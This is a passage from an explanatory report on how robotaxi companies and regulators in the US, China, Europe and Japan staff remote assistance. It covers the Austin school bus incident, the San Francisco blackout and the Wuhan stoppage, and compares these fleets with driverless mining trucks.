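Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, also uses remote assistance, but much of its operators' work has little to do with driving. They remind passengers to fasten seat belts, call those who have left earphones behind and reassure those frightened by a normal manoeuvre, according to Wong in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*.

Driving requests have become less common. Staff told Wong that a robotaxi used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance, but now it can usually drive around the vehicle without help. Passenger requests don't fall in the same way, because they depend on the number of trips and on how many riders are new to the service. After a series of concerts in Guangzhou in 2026, many first-time riders pressed the customer service button to ask where to put luggage or whether they could change their destination. So if the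 same staff also answer passengers, better driving software will raise the number of cars per operator only up to a point.

During a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves. This removed the immediate danger, but one operator then spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside.

Wong also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote operations worker now, rising to 26 by 2035. It isn't clear whether the bank counts everyone employed or only those on duty. If it counts everyone employed, and each desk needs four employees, the estimate is equivalent to about 24 vehicles per person on duty now and about 104 in 2035. If it counts only those on duty, the current figure is about a seventh of Waymo's 43.

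Chinese ratios may also reflect the law more than the technology. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule. Under the old rule, a company would have needed that many operators however good its cars were.

Training limits how quickly a company can add operators. New staff at Pony.ai have about a month of classes and practice, then typically work for six months under one-to-one supervision. Motional's programme takes about 60 days. A company that wants extra operators for an emergency, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, therefore has to train them months in advance.

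### Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat, mainly criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often remote staff intervene. It argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy and that the public should be able to judge. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, also raised concerns about remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

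Waymo replied that competitors could use the request rate to follow its engineering progress. That is plausible, since a falling rate is one of the clearest signs that the software is improving, but it doesn't justify withholding the figure from regulators. Waymo objected to giving such details in a letter that might become public, and Aurora offered Markey a confidential briefing. Regulators could also get the data confidentially. An aircraft company that wants to cite Waymo's 70 agents as a precedent has no such access, so it can't show how much work they do.

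A second criticism concerns Waymo's centres in the Philippines. Markey's office argued that distance increases delay, citing the difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds. Waymo answered that the network route matters much more than distance, since its two US centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart.

For remote assistance, an extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference. A car at 30 mph travels about four feet in that time. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, the car travels 220 feet, and the agent spends nearly all of that time looking at the scene and choosing an answer. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. The criticism applies better to Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose operators can take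 direct control. Tesla disclosed neither its average delay nor its worst case.

Markey's office also objected that Waymo's overseas agents, about half of the total, need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo said it trains them on the road rules where its cars drive and keeps the most complex work in the United States. The letters contain no comparison of error rates between overseas and US agents, which would be the obvious way to resolve the objection.

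Every company also said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, gave Markey's office reason to doubt this.

### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

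The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. In its account, the NTSB answers neither question but places the agent in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against overseas staffing. It does much more to undermine the assurance that a car will reject bad advice.

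Waymo's cars can reject a suggested path that is unsafe in current conditions. In a video that Waymo described to Markey, a car delayed following a suggestion because its own sensors had detected a cyclist about to cross its path. But a car is least able to check advice about something it needed a person to identify. In Austin, a car requested a person's help interpreting the signals on the bus, and the wrong answer removed its reason for waiting.

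The same weakness could remain after a software fix. If cars recognized school buses better, they would have to ask remote staff for help less often, but that wouldn't help a car that still asks and gets the wrong answer. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 because they could pass a stopped school bus after initially slowing or stopping, and said it had already updated them all by November. Most of the incidents that regulators have recorded happened after that (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

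Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. A supervision ratio doesn't measure that. A queueing calculation would count the exchange in Austin as a success because an agent answered the car's request. Waymo says it judges agents on correctness and handling time, but it has published no error rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether agents would give more wrong answers if each had more cars.

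## What happens when many robotaxis need help at the same time?

Waymo's agents normally answer a car within seconds. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to so many requests that some cars waited at junctions for a reply. This is correlated demand, in which one event causes many vehicles to request help at once. A mass stoppage in Wuhan and a hailstorm in Beijing are useful comparisons because the cars stopped for different reasons and in different places.

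### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company started calling cars back to its depots, but only because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return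 them to a depot.

The city's emergency services had run into the problem earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get through.

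Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., but a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field crew would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire, and a dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

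Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The blackout had also increased calls to the city's 911 centre by about 40%, so the dispatchers had little time to spare.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m., probably because empty cars still had to get past dark traffic signals to reach a depot.

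### What the figures count

Waymo at first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

Several later accounts reported the number of stops as the number of stalled cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, referred to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) did the same. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area that day, so they averaged nearly two stops each. The count of stops also includes some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

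| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. |
| Over 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in the affected area |
| 62 to 64 | Stops that ended with someone retrieving the car by hand |
| 42 | Separate incidents with driverless cars reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six a week earlier |

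Sources differ slightly on the number of retrievals. SFCTA reports at least 63. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two, but the city's records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents. Some of the cars that Waymo retrieved had parked out of the way of traffic.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but that figure includes stops of any length, whether two minutes or 50. The harm depends mostly on how long the stops lasted, which Waymo has not published. One bus stuck behind a Waymo car was delayed by 41 minutes.

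### Why a quick check caused a backlog

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that, in the first days after the blackout, outside experts suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the control room. Waymo then gave a different explanation in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, saying that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog. The company said it had introduced these confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

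On an ordinary day, checking crossings at dark signals takes agents little time. If 800 cars each met one dark signal a week and an agent took 30 seconds to confirm each crossing, the work would total less than seven hours a week. On December 20 the cars crossed over 7,000 dark signals, and checking every crossing at 30 seconds each would have taken about 58 hours of agents' time that day.

Waymo's 70 or so agents might have managed those 58 hours of work if it had been spread evenly from noon until the suspension, when it would have occupied about ten of them. But if half the crossings had come in the hour after 5 p.m., and each check had taken two minutes because the junctions were jammed, the company would have needed about 117 agents for San Francisco's dark signals alone. With only 70, the queue would have kept growing, as in the snow example.

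Waymo has not disclosed how many requests it received or how long they took, so it isn't clear whether it had too few agents or used them badly. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor use of agents may have contributed. He wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he had seen inadequate systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. Poor sorting could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

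Smith also noticed that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment. If five cars are waiting in one lane, answering the last car's request first achieves nothing, because that car can't move until the other four have gone. By then the traffic may have changed, and the car may need help again. The Erlang C formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a request is finished once someone has answered it.

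The response deadline also changed during the evening. A car waiting at a junction may be in no danger itself, and on a quiet street it could wait several minutes without much harm. Once an ambulance is behind it, the remote agent has only a few seconds to respond and may not know that the ambulance is there.

### Koopman's and Smith's criticisms

Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout were an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software fault. The cars stopped and requested help in uncertain situations, as designed, but Waymo could not help so many at once. He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having problems.

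According to Waymo, the problems started at about 5 p.m., so following Koopman's advice would have brought the suspension forward by less than an hour. The city's records strengthen his criticism, because they show that firefighters had to move a car at 2:20 p.m. and that dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. A suspension at 3 p.m. would have given the cars two hours to park before the surge. Waymo had also had a warning six months earlier, in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during another emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

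Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and told the commission that it raised no safety or reliability issue for new rules to address. The claim of novelty is hard to accept in a city that has long planned for a major earthquake. Koopman compared the blackout with an earthquake that leaves thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

Smith's main argument is about the cars' design. SAE J3016, an engineering association's standard, defines the levels of driving automation. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. For four years Smith has pushed for the standard to set minimum requirements for the minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify. He would call a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for assistance or reaches a proper minimal risk condition.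 If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

This matters for the supervision ratio because a level 3 vehicle depends on a person being available. With 43 cars per agent, nobody could guarantee an available agent for every car at once. According to Waymo, its cars normally keep driving while they wait for advice, but at a traffic light that is out, they stay put until an agent handles the request. By Smith's test, the same car could be level 4 on most streets and level 3 at a junction where the lights are out.

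A practical objection to Smith's floor is that a car in gridlock may be unable to reach the kerb. It would have to request help before joining the queue for the junction, or cross without it. Designers would have to choose between accepting more requests and relying more on the software. But they would have to choose in advance, and could no longer treat stopping in the lane as an acceptable way to wait.

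### Waymo's changes and the city's doubts

Waymo chose to rely more on its software. It can now mark a district as having a blackout, so cars there need less remote help with dark traffic signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, as saying that cars that receive this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

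If the same event happened again, this would be a better remedy than hiring more staff. One decision about a district could replace thousands of checks, and the number of cars would hardly affect the workload. But the checks are a precaution, and without them safety depends more on each car judging the junction correctly. Waymo says its cars recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases that day.

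The remedy is much less useful when the cause is new. Waymo said it had prepared for such cases by training its hotline staff further, creating a system for prioritizing problems and improving its staffing for major incidents. At the March hearing, its representatives would not say how many people it had added for surges or when its capacity would increase. They also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although the company had already told Markey how many it had of each.

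The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices directly, so that its cars would stay away from emergencies. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, could not commit to that at the hearing. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that the company's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. In its filing, the city asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with each fleet's size, and joint exercises to test them.

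According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks on July 4, 2026. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, and more remote agents could not have recharged them.

On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. Even so, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reported that one car blocked a flooded junction and that flooding disabled another elsewhere in the city. Reducing the fleet early is close to what Koopman had recommended, but it isn't possible when there is no warning, as with a substation fire.

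### The Wuhan stoppage

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, failed in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. From 8:57 p.m., its cars stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some in fast lanes, with hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, and Caixin Global's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026) put it at nearly 100. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city. There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries.

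Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Local media said some spent nearly two hours in the cars. One passenger's screen promised staff within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within seconds and was told there was a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The system repeatedly cut off another passenger's emergency calls from the car, and that passenger had to call the customer service number more than 20 times to get an answer, as 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported.

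The cause remains unconfirmed. Police made a preliminary finding of a system fault, and by September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its repairs. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives the most detailed explanation. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. The passenger's account of a network fault fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* reports similar trouble at Cruise in San Francisco in 2022, when nearly 60 cars lost contact with the company's servers on one day.

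If the lost connection caused the stoppage, even one remote assistant per car could not have kept the cars moving, because the assistants could not have connected to them. Staffing would have mattered afterwards, for answering passengers' calls and sending crews to move the cars, and both apparently fell short. A supervision ratio may not include the people who answer calls or the crews who move cars.

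Wuhan therefore supports Smith's argument more strongly than San Francisco did. Koopman's remedies, an earlier suspension and extra staff, require some warning and a working connection. A rule against stopping in a live lane would apply even when the connection fails, but the car would need enough onboard software and sensors to reach a safer place by itself.

Chinese regulators responded similarly. A mandatory national standard, which reached its final draft in June, requires a car to respond reasonably by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. The commentary describes this as a ban on leaving the problem to remote assistants.

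Chinese ministries also ordered companies across the industry on April 14 to correct safety problems. China then stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars or expand into other cities, according to a Bloomberg News report relayed in Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). San Vicente reported in July that China had resumed authorisations (*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026).

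Apollo Go returned to some outlying parts of Wuhan in August, after about four months. Its updated user terms list network failures, lost communications and power faults among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a car.

### The Beijing hailstorm

Pony.ai's cars had pulled over during the Beijing hailstorm, so nobody had to rescue passengers from a fast lane. The operator who spent hours on the remaining checks and calls told Wong that it was "tense and incredibly busy".

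Wong does not say how many cars she handled. If there were 40, and each check and call took five minutes, one person would need three hours and 20 minutes. Frightened passengers in a hailstorm should not have to wait that long, even if their cars can stay parked at the roadside. Ten operators could do the same work in 20 minutes. Extra staff would have helped here, but in Wuhan they could not have moved the cars if the connection was down.

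## Do road regulators limit the number of vehicles per remote operator?

Some Chinese regulators limit the number of vehicles per remote operator, usually to three. Germany, Japan, Britain and California set no limit in their general rules, but make companies responsible for having capable people available. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance.

### China's one-to-three rule

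The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three autonomous taxis. A taxi company may use remote officers instead of putting one in each car if it can assure safety, the city government approves and the cars stay within designated areas. Officers must be trained, know the routes and be able to take control in an emergency. Buses still need a driver or safety officer on board.

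Read literally, this permission covers none of today's robotaxis, because it applies to "fully autonomous" taxis, which are Level 5 in China's national classification. Today's robotaxis are Level 4, or "highly" automated, and the guidelines require a safety officer inside them. But driverless cars can also run under local rules for testing and demonstration services, and some cities have written the ratio into those rules.

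Shanghai and Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, set limits in 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author compiled with AI tools and describes as not authoritative. Shanghai's measures, in force since October 30, initially require one remote operator per vehicle. A company can apply to have each operator supervise up to three. Jiangmen allows three vehicles per operator from the start and may adjust the limit later. Its operators need 40 hours of professional training and 50 hours of practice controlling test vehicles remotely.

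Shanghai also requires companies to send someone to the scene within 15 minutes if a driverless test or demonstration car breaks down and cannot continue. The city's consultation draft had allowed two hours. Waits of nearly two hours, which some passengers had in Wuhan, would not have broken that rule.

A remote safety officer's duties help explain the ratio. In January 2025 the China Academy of Transportation Sciences, a research institute under the transport ministry, published notes on a draft operating standard for the job. The officer normally watches the vehicles and their surroundings. If something goes wrong, the officer reports it and, depending on how serious it is, takes control of the vehicle, pulls it over or works with staff on the ground. Field staff and customer service agents have separate roles.

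This work is continuous monitoring with remote driving as a backup, whereas Waymo's agents only answer requests. That difference makes the limit of three vehicles much less surprising beside Waymo's 43 cars per agent. The limit is also close to the five vehicles that Coventry University found workable for people monitoring small fleets. The academy's notes add that operating rules for remote safety officers were still unclear at the time, more than a year after the ministry set the limit.

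### Has China relaxed the limit?

Human Progress reposted a newsletter that says the one-to-three requirement "has since loosened". The newsletter cites no new rule, and the limits in Shanghai and Jiangmen suggest that any loosening is at most local. The ministry's guidelines let local authorities set stricter requirements but don't mention weaker ones. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* still lists the guidelines as a trial version, nearly three years after the ministry published them.

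The same newsletter gives better evidence that practice has changed. It reports that Pony.ai told investors in early 2025 that it had reached 20 vehicles per remote operator and was aiming for 30 by the end of that year. Some cities may have approved higher ratios, or Pony.ai may have been counting remote assistants, while the rules count safety officers. Without seeing the approvals, we can't conclude from this figure that any Chinese regulator has accepted 20 vehicles per safety officer.

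The draft of China's new national safety standard would have limited the part that remote staff play in driving Level 4 vehicles, according to *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Sidley based on an AI translation. Remote staff could help in situations the system cannot handle, such as collisions and malfunctions, or when a passenger asks for something. The draft also set requirements for monitoring the connection and managing what the vehicle and remote staff send each other. Sidley mentions no staffing ratio and describes the requirements as largely qualitative, with words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" left undefined.

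Regulators issued the final standard on July 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. It requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. If a vehicle can meet that standard without anyone watching, there is little reason to keep a limit on vehicles per operator that was designed for continuous monitoring. But the standard governs the vehicle, and local authorities can still decide how many people must supervise it.

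### Countries that require capable staff

Germany, Japan, Britain and California differ in whom they hold responsible and in how much they specify.

| Place | Who must be available | How fast | Qualification | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A "technical supervisor" who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres | Without delay once the vehicle signals a need | Engineering or technician's qualification, plus training | No number |
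| Japan | A designated supervisor, in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring post | Immediately, if the monitoring equipment fails | Training by the operator | No general number; authorities assess each service |
| Britain | A licensed operating company | Left to secondary rules | The company must show good repute, sound finances and competence | No number in the Act |
| California | Remote staff, including someone on an emergency line at all times | 30 seconds for calls from first responders | Training; remote drivers also need a licence | No general number apparent |

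Germany's Road Traffic Act, which parliament amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles, comes closest to describing remote assistance. When a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre. The technical supervisor then decides whether to approve it. For instance, a car stopped behind a delivery van could propose crossing a solid centre line to get past. The vehicle must not follow an instruction that would endanger people, and must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if it loses its radio connection.

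The supervisor therefore doesn't have to watch every vehicle constantly, which makes a high ratio legally possible. The duty to act without delay limits the ratio indirectly, because a company needs a second supervisor if two vehicles regularly need attention at once. Germany's 2022 regulation also set unusually high qualifications for supervisors. A company that has to hire engineers or technicians has a strong financial reason to give each of them as many vehicles as the law permits.

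Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, when changes to its Road Traffic Act took effect. A company needs permission from the prefecture's public safety commission, which examines its plan for a particular route or area. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the operation if it isn't. After an accident, the company must send someone to the scene.

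Japan's best-known ratio comes from Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, where one person began remotely supervising three driverless carts in 2021. The service became the country's first at Level 4 in 2023. The carts follow a guide wire under a path about two kilometres long, at no more than 12 km/h. The ratio is the same as China's, but the task is far easier than supervising three taxis in Shanghai because the slow carts can stop almost at once and have only one route to follow.

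Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, any journey without a responsible person in the vehicle needs a licensed operator, a company that must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. A company that relied entirely on its cars to report their own problems would still be responsible for those the cars missed, such as driving into wet concrete. Most of the detail will come in secondary rules, and the government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

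California's 2026 regulations deal separately with remote drivers and remote assistants. A state law also requires companies to run an emergency telephone line, with a person on duty who can immobilise a car or have it moved. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, which would have made a large difference during the San Francisco blackout, when the city's dispatchers spent an average of five minutes on each call to Waymo's hotline. The limit doesn't cover cars waiting at dark traffic lights for an agent's answer, and those cars would wait longer if a company met the limit by moving agents to the telephones.

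### What Senator Markey proposes

On March 31, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would soon introduce a bill on remote assistance. The bill would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how long the network delay can be, and require companies to report on their operations. Markey also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate.

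The announcement doesn't mention a limit on vehicles per person. Donnelly's blog post *Remote assistance operators* says proposed legislation would set one and require staff to work in the United States and hold a local driving licence. Donnelly doesn't name the bill or give the number, so this is weak evidence that Congress is considering a cap.

A single national cap is somewhat at odds with Markey's own investigation. His office argues in its report that standards for remote assistance should depend on how autonomous a company's vehicles are, with much stricter safeguards for a car that has no safety driver on board. By the same reasoning, a company whose cars rarely need help should be allowed more cars per assistant than one whose cars need it every few miles.

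Two related bills would affect staffing less directly. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Safety Data Act in the House in July 2025, and Markey introduced it in the Senate in January 2026. It would make NHTSA require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries. In July 2026 Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which supporters say would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law.

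The data bill could also help regulators assess staffing. Stoppages per mile would give them part of the request rate that every company refused to give Markey. They would also need the number of requests that agents settle while the car keeps moving, and the time staff spend on each request. With all three figures, a regulator could calculate the offered load and check whether a company has enough people.

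### The case for a fixed number

The main advantage of a fixed number is that it's easy to check. An inspector can count the people in a control room and the vehicles on their screens without access to the company's software or request records. A company also can't argue that its latest update has made some staff unnecessary.

A cap also prevents gradual understaffing. Waymo added about 1,000 cars to its fleet between February and October 2026, and a cap would have required it to hire operators first. With only a general duty to have enough staff, a regulator might not learn of a shortage until many cars need help at once.

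A low cap on cars per operator also leaves spare capacity for such an event. With a cap of three, Waymo would have needed about 276 operators for the 829 cars that drove in the affected part of San Francisco. That is more than twice the 117 agents in the earlier estimate for a bad hour of that blackout. The operators would have been available at 5 p.m. that day, though they would have had little to do on most days.

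The labour costs of a limit of three vehicles per operator would remove much of the reason for running driverless taxis, though. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty and about 4,000 on the payroll, compared with Waymo's 70 on duty. If the rule counted only moving cars, Waymo would still have needed about 400 people on duty, assuming an average speed of 20 mph.

A fixed number can also be ambiguous. The Chinese guidelines give a ratio of officers to vehicles but don't specify whether off-duty officers count. A company with 300 vehicles could employ 100 officers and claim to comply. If four employees share each desk in shifts, only 25 would be on duty at a time, or one for every 12 vehicles. The sensible reading is that only officers on duty count, but a rule meant to be easy to check should specify this.

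### The case for a performance duty

The strongest argument against a cap is that a fixed number doesn't account for how often vehicles need help. If each vehicle needs help 3% of the time, an operator with three vehicles spends 9% of the time on requests. If each needs help 30% of the time, the same operator is busy 90% of the time, well above the 70% limit. A cap of three is too strict in the first case and too lax in the second. The same cap also applies to a lone operator and to a large group of operators who share requests, although requests to the group wait far less often.

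Caps can also outlast the technology they were written for. Shanghai's measures run for five years, until October 29, 2031, so the city's limit of three vehicles per operator could still apply to cars much more capable than today's.

 

A performance duty can stay the same while the number of vehicles per operator changes with conditions. Suppose a regulator required companies to answer 99% of requests within ten seconds. Under the earlier assumptions, each vehicle needs help 3% of the time and each request takes one minute, so 20 operators sharing 400 vehicles, or 20 vehicles each, would just comply. If snow tripled the need for help, the same fleet would need 47 operators, or between eight and nine vehicles each. The company could call in more staff or take vehicles off the road.

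One weakness is that the regulator depends on the company's records. Answer times also don't measure whether the answers are right, and in the Austin school bus case the answer was wrong. They also leave out vehicles that never asked for help. Averages hide rare events. Waymo's agents usually answered within seconds, so its figures for an ordinary week in early December 2025 would probably have met a ten-second standard easily. A duty that covered emergencies would have to specify one, such as every car in a district requesting help within the same hour, and require the company to show that it could cope.

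## How do mines run fleets of driverless trucks with a few controllers?

Driverless haul trucks carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. In 2022, Australia had 706 of the world's 1,070 (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*). One controller typically looks after about 25 trucks, compared with an estimated 14 to 23 moving cars per agent at Waymo. Mines can do this because they control nearly everything else on their roads and people outside the control room do much of the work.

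### How an autonomous haulage system works

Central software holds a detailed map of the mine's roads, loading areas and dumps. It assigns each truck a route and reserves the stretch of road ahead for that truck alone, so two trucks never have to work out which should go first.

Komatsu and Caterpillar make most of the world's driverless haul trucks. In Komatsu's system, a program called Dispatch chooses where each truck should load and tip, and another called FrontRunner drives it there, according to Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* (2018). At the loading area, the excavator operator uses a touch screen to show the truck where to stop, and releases it once it is full, as Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system* explains. A routine trip therefore needs nobody in the control room.

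Each truck has radar and lasers, and stops if it detects something in its way. The system also tracks every other vehicle in the area. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a reporter's tour of Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine in a car with high-accuracy GPS. Before the car entered the gated autonomous zone, its occupants logged on to the system and a controller confirmed by radio that the car was visible. The software then placed a virtual bubble around the car, and the trucks slowed or stopped to stay clear of it. A screen in the car showed "permission lines", the routes the trucks were about to take. Every vehicle had an emergency button that could stop the system.

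NSW Resources' *Autonomous mobile mining plant guideline* gives the international standard's definition of autonomous mode, in which the machine performs all its safety-critical functions itself. An operator may give it a destination but doesn't need to take control. A controller can therefore be slow to respond without a truck hitting anything, as long as the truck's own systems work.

A truck that loses its network connection stops. It has no passengers and no public traffic behind it, so it can usually wait much longer than a robotaxi at a busy junction. The wait mainly reduces the mine's production.

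### Who does the work

Hancock Iron Ore's *Mine Controller*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes controllers who monitor the trucks, decide which people and vehicles may enter the autonomous zone, deal with delays and keep records. Another person, called a builder, prepares the virtual roads and work areas that the trucks use.

A pit changes shape as people dig, and the software has only the information they enter. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examines incidents at one Western Australian mine. Seven involved piles of material that nobody had surveyed into the map, and six involved virtual zones that staff had not set up or applied properly.

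Field staff do the work that requires someone in the pit. They maintain the roads, lock areas where people are working, and board trucks that have to be moved manually. They also have to say when the trucks should slow down, because a controller can't see how slippery a road is.

Controllers also override the trucks. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, trucks detected windrows, the banks of earth that mark the edge of a road or dump. If a windrow wasn't on the map and someone cleared the warning, the truck could reverse over it. The robotaxi in Austin that passed a school bus was similarly vulnerable to human error.

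### Can one controller supervise a whole fleet?

Komatsu says that a mine needs "just a single controller per shift" for its entire truck fleet. This is plausible for an average-sized fleet. The company has 579 trucks at 19 sites, or about 30 per site, and Anthony Cook of Modular, a Komatsu company, told Equipment World that a good operator can typically handle up to 30 trucks once the loading and dumping locations are in the system. But according to the same article, the control room typically has two operators, which would mean about 15 trucks each at an average site.

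Mine operators' figures are similar. The BBC reported that Rio Tinto's operations centre in Perth has about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a controller who described the same ratio, "with one builder". If each controller has a builder, the control room has only 12 or 13 trucks per person.

The BBC doesn't say whether Rio Tinto's figure covers all the controllers the company employs or only those on duty. The figure implies about 15 controllers for more than 360 driverless trucks. If the company employed only those 15, three or four would be on duty at a time, each supervising about 100 trucks. The other controller's account makes that unlikely.

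Other driverless mining machines have much lower ratios:

| Machine | Machines per operator | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks at Rio Tinto | About 25 | BBC |
| Haul trucks, with a builder's help | About 25 | A controller quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |
| Haul trucks with Komatsu's system | Up to 30 | Equipment World |
| Semi-autonomous bulldozers | Up to 4 | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |
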